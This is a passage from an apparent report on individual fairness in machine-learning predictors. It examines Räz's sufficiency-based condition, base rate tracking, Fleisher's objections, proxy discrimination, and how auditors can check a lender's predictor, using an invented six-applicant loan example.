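Räz uses the statistical concept of sufficiency to work out how much the condition demands. A statistic is anything one can compute from a description, such as the number of missed payments. It is sufficient for the outcome if, once we know it, the rest of the description does not change the outcome's probability. In the example, the record on the earlier loan is sufficient, because the repayment rate does not vary with income among people with the same record. The whole description is also trivially sufficient.

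A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. It drops all the information it can without making predictions worse, so it puts people in the same group exactly when they have the same outcome distribution. This example has two such outcome groups, one with Ana, Ben and Dee and the other with Cem, Eli and Fay.

Predictions also sort people into groups, each made up of everyone who gets the same prediction. According to Räz's Proposition 34, a predictor satisfies absolute individual fairness if and only if a person's outcome group determines his or her prediction group. Everyone in an outcome group must therefore get the same prediction, though different outcome groups may share one.

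To prove the proposition, first suppose the predictor satisfies the condition. Two people in the same outcome group have the same outcome distribution, so they get the same prediction. Conversely, suppose the outcome group determines the prediction. Two people with the same outcome distribution are in the same outcome group, so they get the same prediction. The proposition adds little to the definition, but it lets us count the permitted yes-or-no predictors as before, with outcome groups in place of cells.

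### Do rich features produce many groups?

Räz thinks they usually do, and that absolute individual fairness is then nearly as empty as the ordinary condition is under Proposition 29. He relies on the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem from the 1930s. As he reads it, the minimal sufficient statistic will not be much coarser than the description unless the descriptions follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal and many other textbook distributions. When the statistic is not much coarser and no two people share a description, nearly everyone is the only member of their outcome group.

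The theorem, however, concerns a different problem, that of repeated independent observations from one distribution with an unknown parameter. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) states that, under suitable assumptions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic with as many dimensions as the parameter. For other models, the number of dimensions grows with the sample. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) includes one of these assumptions in its statement of the theorem, that all the distributions in the family allow the same values. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are an example of an exponential family. The number of heads contains everything the tosses reveal about the bias, and it is still a single number after a thousand tosses.

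An applicant's file is not a sample of this kind. Income, debt and application number are single measurements of different things, so adding a column does not amount to tossing the coin again. The unknown is also much simpler than a parameter on a continuous scale, because the applicant either repays or does not. That leaves only two distributions to tell apart: q₁, the distribution of descriptions among people who repay, and q₀, the distribution among people who do not. For the parallel problem of treated and untreated patients, *Sufficient Covariate, Propensity Variable and Doubly Robust Estimation* (2015) gives the ratio of the two densities as a minimal sufficient statistic. By Bayes' rule,

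P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [q₁(x) / q₀(x)],

so the ratio and the chance of repaying determine each other. For a yes-or-no outcome, the minimal sufficient statistic is therefore always one number, P(Y = 1 | x), whether x is a single word or a complete genome.

Medical researchers rely on this fact when they match treated and untreated patients on a single "propensity score", the probability of receiving the treatment. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) likens this score to a minimal sufficient statistic. A theorem in *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) shows that, for outcomes of any kind, the distribution P(Y | x) is the smallest sufficient statistic. The theorem holds however the descriptions are distributed, so they need not belong to an exponential family.

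Räz's conclusion can still be true, because every applicant can have a different chance of repaying. If that chance rises steadily with exact income, no two applicants with different incomes have the same chance, and the condition permits anything. But detailed features can also produce only a few outcome groups, meaning groups of applicants with the same chance of repaying. Suppose the file records whether the applicant paid on time in each of the last twelve months, which makes 4,096 possible descriptions. If the chance of repaying depends only on the number of on-time payments, there are at most 13 outcome groups. If DNA had no bearing on repayment, six applicants described only by their genomes would form one group, and the lender would have to treat them all alike.

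The theorem also doesn't separate the strict cases from the empty ones when the outcome is a quantity. Suppose the lender wants to predict a borrower's usual monthly income from twelve noisy readings. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread, the average reading is a sufficient statistic. This is an exponential family, the favourable case in Räz's argument, but two applicants will almost never have exactly the same average. Nearly everyone is therefore in a group of one, which is what Räz feared would happen in the unfavourable case.

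### Six chances or two settled facts

Räz gives no numerical example, so this report adds one below, with invented chances. It assumes that the descriptions are detailed enough to tell all six applicants apart.

| Applicant | If the outcome is still uncertain: chance of repaying | If the outcome is a settled fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | repays |
| Ben | 0.93 | repays |
| Cem | 0.35 | does not repay |
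| Dee | 0.88 | repays |
| Eli | 0.30 | does not repay |
| Fay | 0.62 | repays |

If the six chances are real, every applicant is in a separate outcome group, because no two chances are equal. All 64 yes-or-no predictors then pass, including the one that approves only Cem and Eli, the two applicants least likely to repay.

Now suppose that each person's outcome is already settled but the lender doesn't know it. Each person's chance of repaying is then 0 or 1, which leaves two outcome groups and four permitted predictors. The lender may approve everybody, nobody, the four who would repay, or the two who would not. With the same detailed descriptions, whether the condition rules out no predictors or all but four therefore depends on the view of probability.

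In practice, the settled-fact version is even stricter than one would expect from the number four, because a predictor must give everyone the same prediction if even one repayer has the same inputs as one defaulter. For example, a lender whose predictor receives only the earlier loan and income cannot distinguish Fay from Cem and Eli, so all three get the same prediction. Fay must also get the same prediction as Ana, because both would repay, so all six predictions must be equal.

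Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, derives the settled-fact version from group fairness. He starts with equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same average score among people who would repay, and the same average score among people who would not. He then supposes that this condition holds for every possible way of dividing people into groups. Some of these divisions put Ana and Dee each in a group of one, so their scores must match. Everyone with the same true outcome must therefore get the same score, a condition Stewart calls Perfect Non-Discrimination. He doesn't think it is sufficient for fairness, because it is satisfied by a constant score and by a score that ranks everyone who would repay below everyone who would not.

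The version with six chances rules out no predictors, partly because the discrete metric treats 0.95 and 0.93 as no more alike than 0.95 and 0.30. A lender could instead use the difference between two people's chances as their distance. Ana's and Ben's approval probabilities could then differ by at most 0.02. Because no two applicants would be a full 1 apart, only two of the 64 yes-or-no predictors would pass, the one that approves everyone and the one that rejects everyone. The settled-fact version would still permit four, because its distances are already 0 or 1, so the uncertain view would become the stricter of the two.

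### What is one person's chance of repaying?

We cannot use records of who repaid to determine which view is right. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, point out that events like one person's five-year survival do not repeat, and that researchers in many disciplines have debated individual probabilities for decades without settling the matter. When descriptions are coarse enough that many people share each one, a probability naturally means the proportion of those people who have the outcome, but this meaning fails when each person has a unique description.

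One can also imagine that Nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome, but we cannot tell from observed outcomes whether those probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie in between. In an example from Dwork, Kim and colleagues, half the population is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and no feasible computation can tell the halves apart. A model that gives everyone a chance of 1/2 then fits the observations as well as the true probabilities do. Absolute individual fairness allows the lender to treat the two halves differently if the chances are 0 and 1, but requires it to treat everyone the same if everyone's chance is 1/2. An auditor with limited computing power could not tell from the data which requirement applied.

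Data can refute some claims about chances. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can measure the average outcome in a large enough class of people and reject a model whose average prediction for that class differs. But absolute individual fairness depends on whether two particular people have equal chances, and each person belongs to many classes with different averages. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates it with an insurer that asks only for a client's age. The insurer computes the client's risk as someone born in a given year, which is not the same as his risk as a man. We therefore cannot test a rule that every premium must equal the individual's own risk.

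*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) goes further and argues that every probability depends on a choice of what to take into account. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. Höltgen presumes that they looked up the rate for women with a particular gene mutation, and notes that other doctors might use other categories. Even roulette odds depend on what the gambler leaves out. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used a device that predicted results better than odds based on the wheel's symmetry did. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues similarly that talk of the "true" P(Y | x) in machine learning takes the choice of x for granted.

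If Höltgen is right, a lender who uses absolute individual fairness doesn't have to choose a metric but still has to choose features. The six applicants illustrate this when each person's chance of repaying is the repayment rate among applicants with the same description. The last two columns show the number of yes-or-no predictors that pass.

| Features | Repayment rates | Absolute individual fairness | Discrete metric on the features |
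|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 for everybody | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier loan | Ana, Ben, Dee 1; Cem, Eli, Fay 1/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier loan, income | the same | 4 | 8 |
| Earlier loan, income, group | Ana, Ben, Dee 1; Cem 0; Eli, Fay 1/2 | 8 | 16 |
| Application number | Ana, Ben, Dee, Fay 1; Cem, Eli 0 | 4 | 64 |

Under absolute individual fairness, a longer list of features can make the requirement stricter, as the last row shows. This can't happen under the discrete metric on the features. The features also affect which decisions meet the requirement. A lender who approves only Ana, Ben and Dee meets it when descriptions contain the earlier loan and income, but violates it when they contain the application number, because Fay would repay too.

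The rates in the last row are just the outcomes themselves, and nobody knows those when a new application arrives. A lender with detailed files would have to estimate the chances with a model that learns from other borrowers, and the model would then decide who is alike. If the lender uses its own model for this, any predictor computed from the model's estimates alone passes automatically. (The estimates may also be wrong in a systematic way if the repayment records are biased.)

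### Comparing groups by their base rates

Eva considers this kind of dependence on a second model a basic flaw in the condition that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed. His example is an algorithm that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. To apply individual fairness, someone must say which viewers are similar with respect to liking the film. The obvious way is to weight each trait by how well it predicts the outcome, which requires a second algorithm to find the weights. That algorithm might be unfair too. Checking it for individual fairness would require another similarity metric, and so on without end, while exempting it from every fairness requirement would mean trusting it blindly. Equally accurate algorithms may also give very different metrics.

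Dwork, Hardt and colleagues suggest that people might have a say in how they are compared. Eva replies that a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about racial politics might choose a metric that does not account for racial bias, which would hardly make the algorithm fair.

He prefers to compare groups. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome. His criterion, base rate tracking, requires that for two groups G and H,

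average score in G − average score in H = base rate of G − base rate of H.

Eva splits this into two requirements. The gap in scores between two groups must be no larger than the gap in their base rates, which is individual fairness applied to groups, and it must be no smaller, which is the group counterpart of the Inverse Lipschitz Condition. In Eva's view, two groups are exactly as similar with respect to an outcome as their base rates are, so nobody has to choose a metric or ask a panel. Individuals have no such internal statistics, so they can't be compared in this way.

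But someone still has to choose the groups. The linear model from the discussion of weights, for example, gives Ana and Ben 0.9, Dee 0.6, Cem 0.3, and Eli and Fay 0.2.

| Groups compared | Gap in base rates | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group a and group b | 0 | 0.37 |
| High and low income | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Earlier loan repaid and not repaid | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The scores differ too much between the groups in the first two pairs and too little between those in the last. A lender would pass the half of the criterion that corresponds to individual fairness if audited only by repayment record, but would fail it if audited by income. Eva has protected groups in mind, which is a reasonable way to choose the features to audit by. The choice then depends on a judgement about which features deserve protection, which the base rates do not determine.

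Dividing people into smaller and smaller groups leads back to absolute individual fairness. In a group of one, the base rate is 0 or 1. The cap on score gaps then requires equal scores for any two people with the same outcome, which is the settled-fact version of Räz's condition. Full base rate tracking would also require a score gap of 1 between anyone who repays and anyone who does not, which only a perfect predictor achieves.

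Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises the same difficulty for calibration within groups. A predictor is calibrated in this sense if, in each group, 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Hu disputes the conclusion, which many writers draw, that a given score then "means the same" for everyone. Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups and that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in all of them, because one can always group together the people whom an imperfect predictor gets wrong. In Hu's view, the reference class problem affects every attempt to derive fairness to individuals from statistics about groups.

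Eva can answer that he only means to detect unfairness between groups. He accepts that the cap on score gaps does not detect a swap within a group. If the lender exchanged Ana's and Cem's scores, the average for group a would stay the same, although Ana would repay and Cem would not. He suggests adding other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration, to catch such cases.

With these additions, base rate tracking contributes little. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that calibration already implies base rate tracking, and that base rate tracking conflicts with equalised odds except in trivial cases. The conflict follows from a short calculation. Under equalised odds, people who would repay have the same average score s₁ in both groups, and people who would not have the same average score s₀. If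 the base rates are μ and ν, the gap between the groups' average scores is (μ − ν)(s₁ − s₀). When μ and ν differ, this equals μ − ν only if s₁ − s₀ = 1, so everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone else 0. The cap alone does not conflict with equalised odds. Because s₁ and s₀ are never more than 1 apart, any predictor that satisfies equalised odds meets the cap automatically.

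## Deciding which differences between people may count

Someone must decide which differences matter, both when choosing groups for auditing a lender and when choosing features for comparing its applicants. Räz concludes from the extreme feature spaces that IF is a formal condition, and that it becomes substantive only once somebody restricts the metric and the features. The inequality can be applied to any list of features. A lender that compares the six applicants by everything except their group and a lender that compares them only by their group can both truthfully report that they satisfy IF. Most people would defend the first list and reject the second, but their reasons would come from their views about lending and fairness, not from IF.

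### An old complaint about like cases

In a passage quoted in *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach 2021), Aristotle holds that justice means equality for equal persons, but warns against overlooking the question of what they must be equal in. He argued that the best flutes should go to the best players, not the best born, because good birth doesn't help anyone play. That answer depends on what flutes are for. A city that distributed flutes by birth could also treat like cases alike, by giving equally good flutes to equally well-born players.

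In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that lawyers and philosophers should give up the language of equality. He held that the principle of treating likes alike has no content until we add outside values to determine which people and treatments are alike, and that once we have those values, the principle is superfluous. *The Substance of Equality* (Waldron 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, illustrates the argument with a country where every citizen has the right to demonstrate but the police break up only black citizens' demonstrations. The black citizens seem to be asking for equal treatment, but a ban on all demonstrations would not satisfy them, because they want a right that they have as citizens, whatever happens to anybody else. Similarly, if a lender's rule is that everyone who repaid an earlier loan gets a new one, Dee is entitled to a loan because she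 repaid, and Ana's loan adds nothing to Dee's case.

IF escapes part of this argument, because a metric can specify who is alike without specifying what anyone is owed. Dwork and colleagues point out that the same metric of creditworthiness suits an advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with poor credit. If the lender compares applicants by the earlier loan alone, Dee must get the same prediction as Ana, even if nobody has settled whether either should get a loan. If the lender has approved Ana by mistake, the comparison helps Dee, because the lender must either approve Dee too or withdraw Ana's approval. *In Defense of Equality*, a reply to Westen, defends equality in general in the same way. It concedes that the concept is insufficient by itself but calls it necessary, because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters.

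In reply, Waldron accepts that arguments about equality depend mostly on principles about who should get what, but he thinks we often have to argue about those principles by appealing to a deeper kind of equality, the equal worth of human beings. That idea counts against a lender who lists the group as a feature because he thinks less of its members. Waldron also describes a party guest, the only redhead present, who announces that redheads should always get a double helping of cake. We suspect that he chose the criterion for its result. We would suspect the same of a lender who added the time of application to the list after noticing that it separates Ana from Ben. Neither idea settles whether income belongs on the list, and reasonable lenders could disagree about that.

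### Fleisher's four objections

Fleisher raises the emptiness objection and three others against individual fairness. He accepts that individual fairness is useful but denies that it can define fairness or replace other checks.

His simplest objection is that people can be treated similarly and still unfairly. Rejecting everyone is one example. In another, designers build a reoffending risk score that satisfies IF, then raise everybody's score by the same large amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the scores still satisfy IF, even though every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason.

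He also doubts that we can trust people to supply the metric. Averaging many judges' answers removes random errors, but if most judges place group b too far from group a, the average will too, and metric elicitation will reproduce the prejudice.

His third objection is the complaint about emptiness, which he supports with an example of two universities. The first trains a model on its past admissions, which favored white applicants over equally qualified black applicants. The model learns this preference and predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The second university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores, since the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test preparation. Its model learns to treat a white applicant with a 1400 and a black applicant with a 1250 as similar. Both models use race,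 and each satisfies IF under a suitable metric.

Both metrics can measure the distance between two applicants in SAT points, after adding c points to every black applicant's score. If c is 150, a black applicant with 1250 and a white applicant with 1400 are at distance 0. If c is −150, they are 300 points apart, and a black applicant needs 1400 to count as similar to a white applicant with 1250. The metrics differ only in the sign of c, and IF works equally well with either. Fleisher concludes that we can tell the universities apart only by making a moral judgement about when it is fair to take race into account.

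Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student. The committee's indecision suggests that Bridget is exactly as far from the ideal as Claire was before the new score and as Claire is now. But the new score moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can match both judgments.

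This is a good argument against ranking applicants on a single scale of merit, but IF only requires a limit on how differently the college may treat each pair. A committee that cannot rank Bridget and Claire could still agree that their chances of admission should differ by no more than 0.1. The committee would have to judge that limit directly, because it could not calculate it from the applicants' merits.

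Fleisher finds one answer to the third objection promising. On this answer, the moral judgements do come first, but a metric is still useful because it collects them in one place, so that people can use the inequality to find violations nobody had noticed. The metric also makes the judgements explicit, so an applicant who learns that c is −150 knows exactly what to object to. But a university can be open about a metric that it cannot justify, so critics still need arguments about which features should count.

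### What should count and what gets measured

Even people who agree on what should count may be unable to observe it directly. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, the qualities on which a decision should ideally depend, from the observed space, the measurements the decision-maker has. A college might want to admit people with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. It cannot see grit, so it uses scores from a self-report questionnaire. Similarly, IQ tests stand in for intelligence, and grades for success at school. Friedler and colleagues define fairness as similar treatment of people who are similar in the construct space. A college can only enforce similar treatment in the observed space, so it needs an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

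One assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people are almost the same in both spaces. Suppose the distances differ by at most 0.01. Two equally able applicants are then at most 0.01 apart in the college's records, and if the predictor satisfies IF on those records, their chances of admission differ by at most 0.01. Under this assumption, the college can compare applicants by their measured features. Friedler and colleagues describe the assumption as very strong and show that without it, fairness in their sense is no longer guaranteed.

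Their other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the relevant groups have almost the same distribution of the qualities that matter. Any large gap between the groups' measurements must then come from the way the college measures, so the college is justified in equalising the groups' results. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a rule avoids discrimination if it gives the groups nearly the same distribution of decisions. They define discrimination as distorting the distances between groups more than the distances within them.

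An invented example shows the effect of this choice. Three applicants from group a have true abilities of 90, 60 and 30, and so do three from group b. The admissions test measures group a correctly but understates everyone in group b by 20 points, so group b's scores are 70, 40 and 10. If the college trusts the test, it treats equally able applicants from the two groups as 20 points apart. If each point allows a difference of 0.01 in the chance of admission, IF lets their chances differ by up to 0.2. If the college instead assumes that the groups are equal, it attributes the gap between their average scores of 60 and 40 to the test and adds 20 points to every score in group b.

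Suppose instead that the test was accurate and the abilities in group b really are 70, 40 and 10. The same correction then treats an applicant with an ability of 70 as equal to one with an ability of 90. The college sees the same six scores in both cases, so it cannot tell from them which assumption is true.

The assumption "We're all equal" allows individuals to differ in ability. In the example, the groups have identical distributions of ability, but each contains one person with 90 and another with 30, and the assumption gives the college no reason to treat those two alike. "We're all equal" is easy to misread as the claim that all individuals are the same. Räz cites Friedler and colleagues for the phrase "We're all alike" and connects it with the feature space in which everybody has the same description.

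Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups do differ, but the college should act as if they did not, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. A college that sees itself as a social equaliser might adopt this assumption, while one that wants to reward achievement at the time of application might trust its measurements. The college must therefore decide what it is selecting for before it can judge how well its features measure that quality.

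### Tests for a feature

The most natural test is whether a feature is relevant to the task. This excludes the lender's application number, which carries no information about whether a new borrower will repay. Whether the other features are relevant depends on what the lender already knows. Suppose again that Ana, Ben, Dee and Fay would repay a new loan and Cem and Eli would not.

| Feature | Repayment rates by this feature alone | Effect once the earlier loan is known |
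|---|---|---|
| Income | high 1, low 1/2 | none |
| Group | a 2/3, b 2/3 | Cem's rate falls from 1/3 to 0, Eli's and Fay's rises from 1/3 to 1/2 |

Income is relevant when tested alone but not when tested alongside the earlier loan, while the reverse is true of group membership. A lender who tests the columns one at a time can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who considers them together.

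A relevance test also allows features that most people would want to exclude. Race predicts success at Fleisher's first university because others treat black students badly. One could reply that race is not *morally* relevant there, but then using the test requires deciding what should count, which is the original problem.

Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that the verbal questions in the SAT function differently for African-American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. They think ordinary statistical methods can handle random noise that affects everyone alike. Errors that lower one group's scores are more serious, because individual fairness then permits treating people differently when they do not really differ.

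Suppose the lender's records often miss repayments in cash, and members of group b more often pay in cash. Fay's "did not repay" may then be a mistake, and this test would exclude the earlier loan. That would hurt Dee, because only her repaid loan distinguishes her from Cem, Eli and Fay, and without it the lender would compare her with them by income. The lender would do better to correct the records, for example by asking Fay for a receipt. The errors may also be hard to detect, because a gap between two groups' records could reflect a real difference, as with the admissions test.

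A lender that deletes a protected trait from its data may still have other columns that reveal it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give an example from American cities. Neighbourhoods where lenders once refused loans to black residents, a practice known as redlining, now have more heat-absorbing pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter on average. A model that used neighbourhood temperature could continue an old racial policy even though race is not one of its inputs.

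Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define such stand-ins, or proxies, using logic and background knowledge about which combinations of features occur among real people. A feature is a proxy for a protected trait if, in some context that mentions neither, the trait is uncertain until we learn the feature and certain afterwards. For example, in a German set of credit records, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so a single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. One applicant, Yahya, receives a good credit rating for a combination of reasons that includes being single and wanting a car. Gender is not among the reasons, but the combination applies only to men, so they count this as proxy discrimination.

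If the six loan applicants make up the whole population, this definition excludes almost everything. High income is a proxy for group a, because only Ana and Ben have it. The earlier loan is also a proxy, because low-income applicants come from both groups but the only one who repaid is Dee, from group b. Deleting the group and both proxies would leave all six applicants with the same description. Such coincidences are rarer in larger populations, but become more common again as the list of features grows. The definition also misses weaker links. If just one woman took out a car loan, the combination would no longer reveal gender with certainty, so the car loan would stop being a proxy in that context, even if 99 per cent of the people with that combination were men.

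Sonna and Grastien also prove that, wherever a proxy exists, two rules can make the same decision about every real person even though only one uses the protected trait. For example, "approve everyone with a high income" and "approve everyone in group a who repaid" both select Ana and Ben. Checking whether the lender's rule mentions the group therefore reveals little about how it treats these six people. A lender might still use income because it affects the ability to repay, much as the European guidelines allowed insurers to keep true risk factors correlated with sex. Someone would then have to decide when a trait's relevance justifies using it despite its being a proxy.

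*Control.* Friedler and colleagues report the economist John Roemer's view that people should be held responsible for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. This test excludes the group and seems to allow the earlier loan. It also fits the European survey on insurance, where the two grounds for different premiums that people liked least were sex and age, which nobody chooses.

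Control comes in degrees, however. Dee's low income may result from parental leave, which is partly a choice but also depends on who else could look after the child. Repaying the earlier loans also reflects more than effort, because Ana had a high income when she repaid hers and Dee had a low one. Roemer suggests that people who disagree about control often disagree about the age up to which society should equalize opportunities, and a lender can't settle that from its data. There are also choices that a lender shouldn't consider, such as religion, because few people would accept a loan condition that gave them a reason to change theirs.

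The tests therefore conflict even in a file with three columns. The earlier loan does well on relevance and fairly well on control but fails the strict proxy test. Group membership passes or fails the relevance test depending on the other columns. Anyone who wants a definite list of permitted features has to rank the tests, and individual fairness can be applied with any ranking.

### When deleting the group causes the unfairness

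*Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) interprets "treating like cases alike" as implicitly meaning "regardless of the sensitive feature", so that the distance between two people takes no account of, say, their race or sex. It presents this as compatible with fairness through unawareness, the practice of leaving the sensitive feature out of the model. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues take the opposite approach and support it with a case in which not knowing people's group membership causes the harm.

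In one minority group, families and teachers steer the most talented students towards science and engineering and the less talented towards finance, while those in the majority do the reverse. An organisation that wants talented people but knows only the majority's customs recruits from finance. Even if it hires from both groups at equal rates, it gets the less talented people from the minority.

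Suppose for simplicity that each group has 100 students, 50 of them talented, and that everyone follows the custom.

| | Engineering | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 50 talented | 50 less talented |
| Majority | 50 less talented | 50 talented |

Half of the engineers and half of the finance students are talented, so if the organisation compares people by subject alone, it cannot tell who is more likely to be talented. Under the discrete metric, individual fairness then requires it to treat the minority's talented engineers exactly like the majority's less talented ones. The only permitted yes-or-no rule that hires all the talented people is one that hires everybody. The talented minority students have a real grievance, because they studied what talented people in their community study, and the organisation treats that choice as no evidence of talent, or as evidence against it.

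Adding the group to the description solves this problem but also allows a rule that refuses the whole minority. There are now four cells, so IF permits 16 yes-or-no rules, including one that hires all 100 talented students. A better metric uses the group to interpret the subject, without treating group membership as a difference in itself. It puts the minority's engineers at distance 0 from the majority's finance students, and the remaining two cells at distance 0 from each other. This leaves two cells and four permitted rules, all of which treat the talented people in both groups alike.

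The organisation must then also give its predictor each person's group. Otherwise the fairer metric would force it to treat everybody the same, as happened when a regulator compared applicants by repayment record but the lender's predictor had only their incomes. A law that keeps group membership out of the model can therefore prevent the organisation from making useful predictions that satisfy the fairer metric.

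Several proposals use group membership to interpret a person's features. Dwork and colleagues describe a form of affirmative action that adjusts the metric so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, on the view that unequal access to resources has left some potential undeveloped. Fleisher's comparison of 1250 with 1400 works in the same way, as does adding 20 points to the test scores of group b. Sonna and Grastien use the term "aptitudes" for task-relevant qualities that show up as different features in different groups, and they count a decision as fair if it treats equivalent aptitudes equivalently. Their method needs a function that translates one group's features into the other's. They assume that every aptitude can occur in every group, but someone must still justify the translation, because a prejudiced one could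 also meet the method's mathematical requirements.

### Equal risk and unequal histories

In all these examples, the organisation uses the group to estimate a person's present ability more accurately. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that fairness can require attention to a person's background even when the estimate is already accurate. They adapt the old principle to say that people with *morally equivalent* sets of features should get the same treatment, and apply it to a mortgage lender whose model predicts default reliably. A single mother has gaps in her employment because she cannot find affordable childcare. A couple live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. A fourth applicant has had none of these disadvantages but has the same risk of default, and the model treats all four alike.

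Absolute individual fairness would require treating the four applicants alike, because they are equally likely to repay. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that the applicants' cases are only superficially alike. Unjust social conditions partly explain the first three applicants' risk, and this is a reason to treat them more leniently, for example by offering a better interest rate. The model's accuracy does not refute this argument, because injustice affects both the features that the model receives, such as the postcode, and the risk that it predicts. The model can therefore remain accurate for as long as the injustice lasts.

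They therefore reject deleting protected features, for three reasons. Other features can act as proxies for the deleted ones, which makes deletion ineffective. Even if it worked, neutral rules would affect people unequally because they start from unequal positions. Deletion also hides how far race or gender influences the results. They consider this the most important problem, because a lender who cannot see that influence cannot tell which people are really in similar positions.

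Adding the missing information would not guarantee the treatment they want, because IF limits differences in treatment without requiring any. If the lender records that the couple live in a redlined district, IF may permit a lower rate for them than for the fourth applicant, but it would also permit the same rate or a higher one. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach can require leniency only because their idea of procedural justice also demands different treatment for different cases.

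The lender also can't give race one weight and sex another and add them up. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach borrow a hypothetical example from the philosopher Katharine Jenkins in which black women are employed at higher rates than both white women and black men, because poverty pushes them into paid work and employers consider them suitable for domestic service. Adding a disadvantage for being black to one for being a woman would wrongly predict that black women have the lowest employment rate. A separate category for black women would avoid this error, but refusing a loan might still harm a black woman more than a white woman in a similar financial position, because the black woman may face more disadvantages in other parts of her life.

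Under this proposal, lenient approval can hurt the people it is meant to help, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused her. The lender's features do not capture this harm. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach mention lower rates and outside support, which avoid some of this danger. They also say that it may often be better to change laws and institutions than to adjust an algorithm. If the lender is unsure how much injustice has affected an applicant, they want it to give her the benefit of the doubt for now and gather more information, while weighing the loss of privacy. One objection is that so much caution would paralyse lending. They answer that speed has little value when quick decisions keep an injustice going, and that a lender can approve a loan while it is still undecided about the borrower.

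## Checking a predictor that satisfies the requirement

Individual fairness usually leaves a lender some choice of predictor, so a lender can defend every feature on its list and still treat people badly. Once an auditor has confirmed that a predictor satisfies the inequality, they should find out how much choice the lender had and how the lender used it.

### Count the pairs that the requirement constrains

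With total variation, individual fairness constrains only pairs less than 1 apart. Under the discrete metric, these are the pairs with identical descriptions. The six applicants form fifteen pairs, nine of which have one member from each group.

| Features compared | Constrained pairs | Constrained pairs across groups | Applicants in no constrained pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9 | none |
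| Earlier loan | 6 | 4 | none |
| Earlier loan, income | 4 | 2 | Dee |
| Earlier loan, income, group | 2 | 0 | Cem, Dee |
| Application number | 0 | 0 | all six |

An auditor worried about discrimination against group b should look at the third column first. When the description includes the group, that column is 0, and a pass gives no information about how the lender treats one group compared with the other. The last column matters to individuals. When the lender compares applicants by loan and income, Dee learns nothing about her own treatment from a pass.

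The share of constrained pairs can be misleadingly small in a large dataset. If 10,000 applicants fall into 100 equal cells, individual fairness constrains only about 1 per cent of the pairs, but each applicant's prediction must match those of 99 others.

With a graded metric, the auditor can take each pair of people at a positive distance, divide the difference in their predictions by that distance, and find the largest ratio. IF holds when that ratio is at most 1 and people at distance 0 have equal predictions. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out that a largest ratio always exists on a finite dataset, whatever the model. The auditor can also look for violations in a random sample. A sample of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, so if one pair in 1,000 violates the condition, the sample will include about five violations on average, by a formula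 from Ben-David and colleagues.

These calculations cover only the people on file. To test for future applicants, the auditor can alter descriptions slightly and measure how much the predictions change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that the two approaches are equivalent in principle, because a predictor satisfies IF with constant L exactly when changing any description by at most ρ changes its prediction by at most Lρ. But some altered descriptions may fit nobody who will ever apply, and Ben-David and colleagues warn that counting such hypothetical people can make a test too strict.

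### Compute the largest gap between groups

Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance to work out how far two groups' approval rates can differ under IF. Imagine each group as a heap of earth spread evenly over its members' descriptions, so that a group of three has a third of its heap at each member. Moving earth takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance it travels, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to reshape one heap into the other. By their Theorem 3.3, if total variation measures differences between predictions and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in approval rates that IF permits equals the earthmover distance between the groups.

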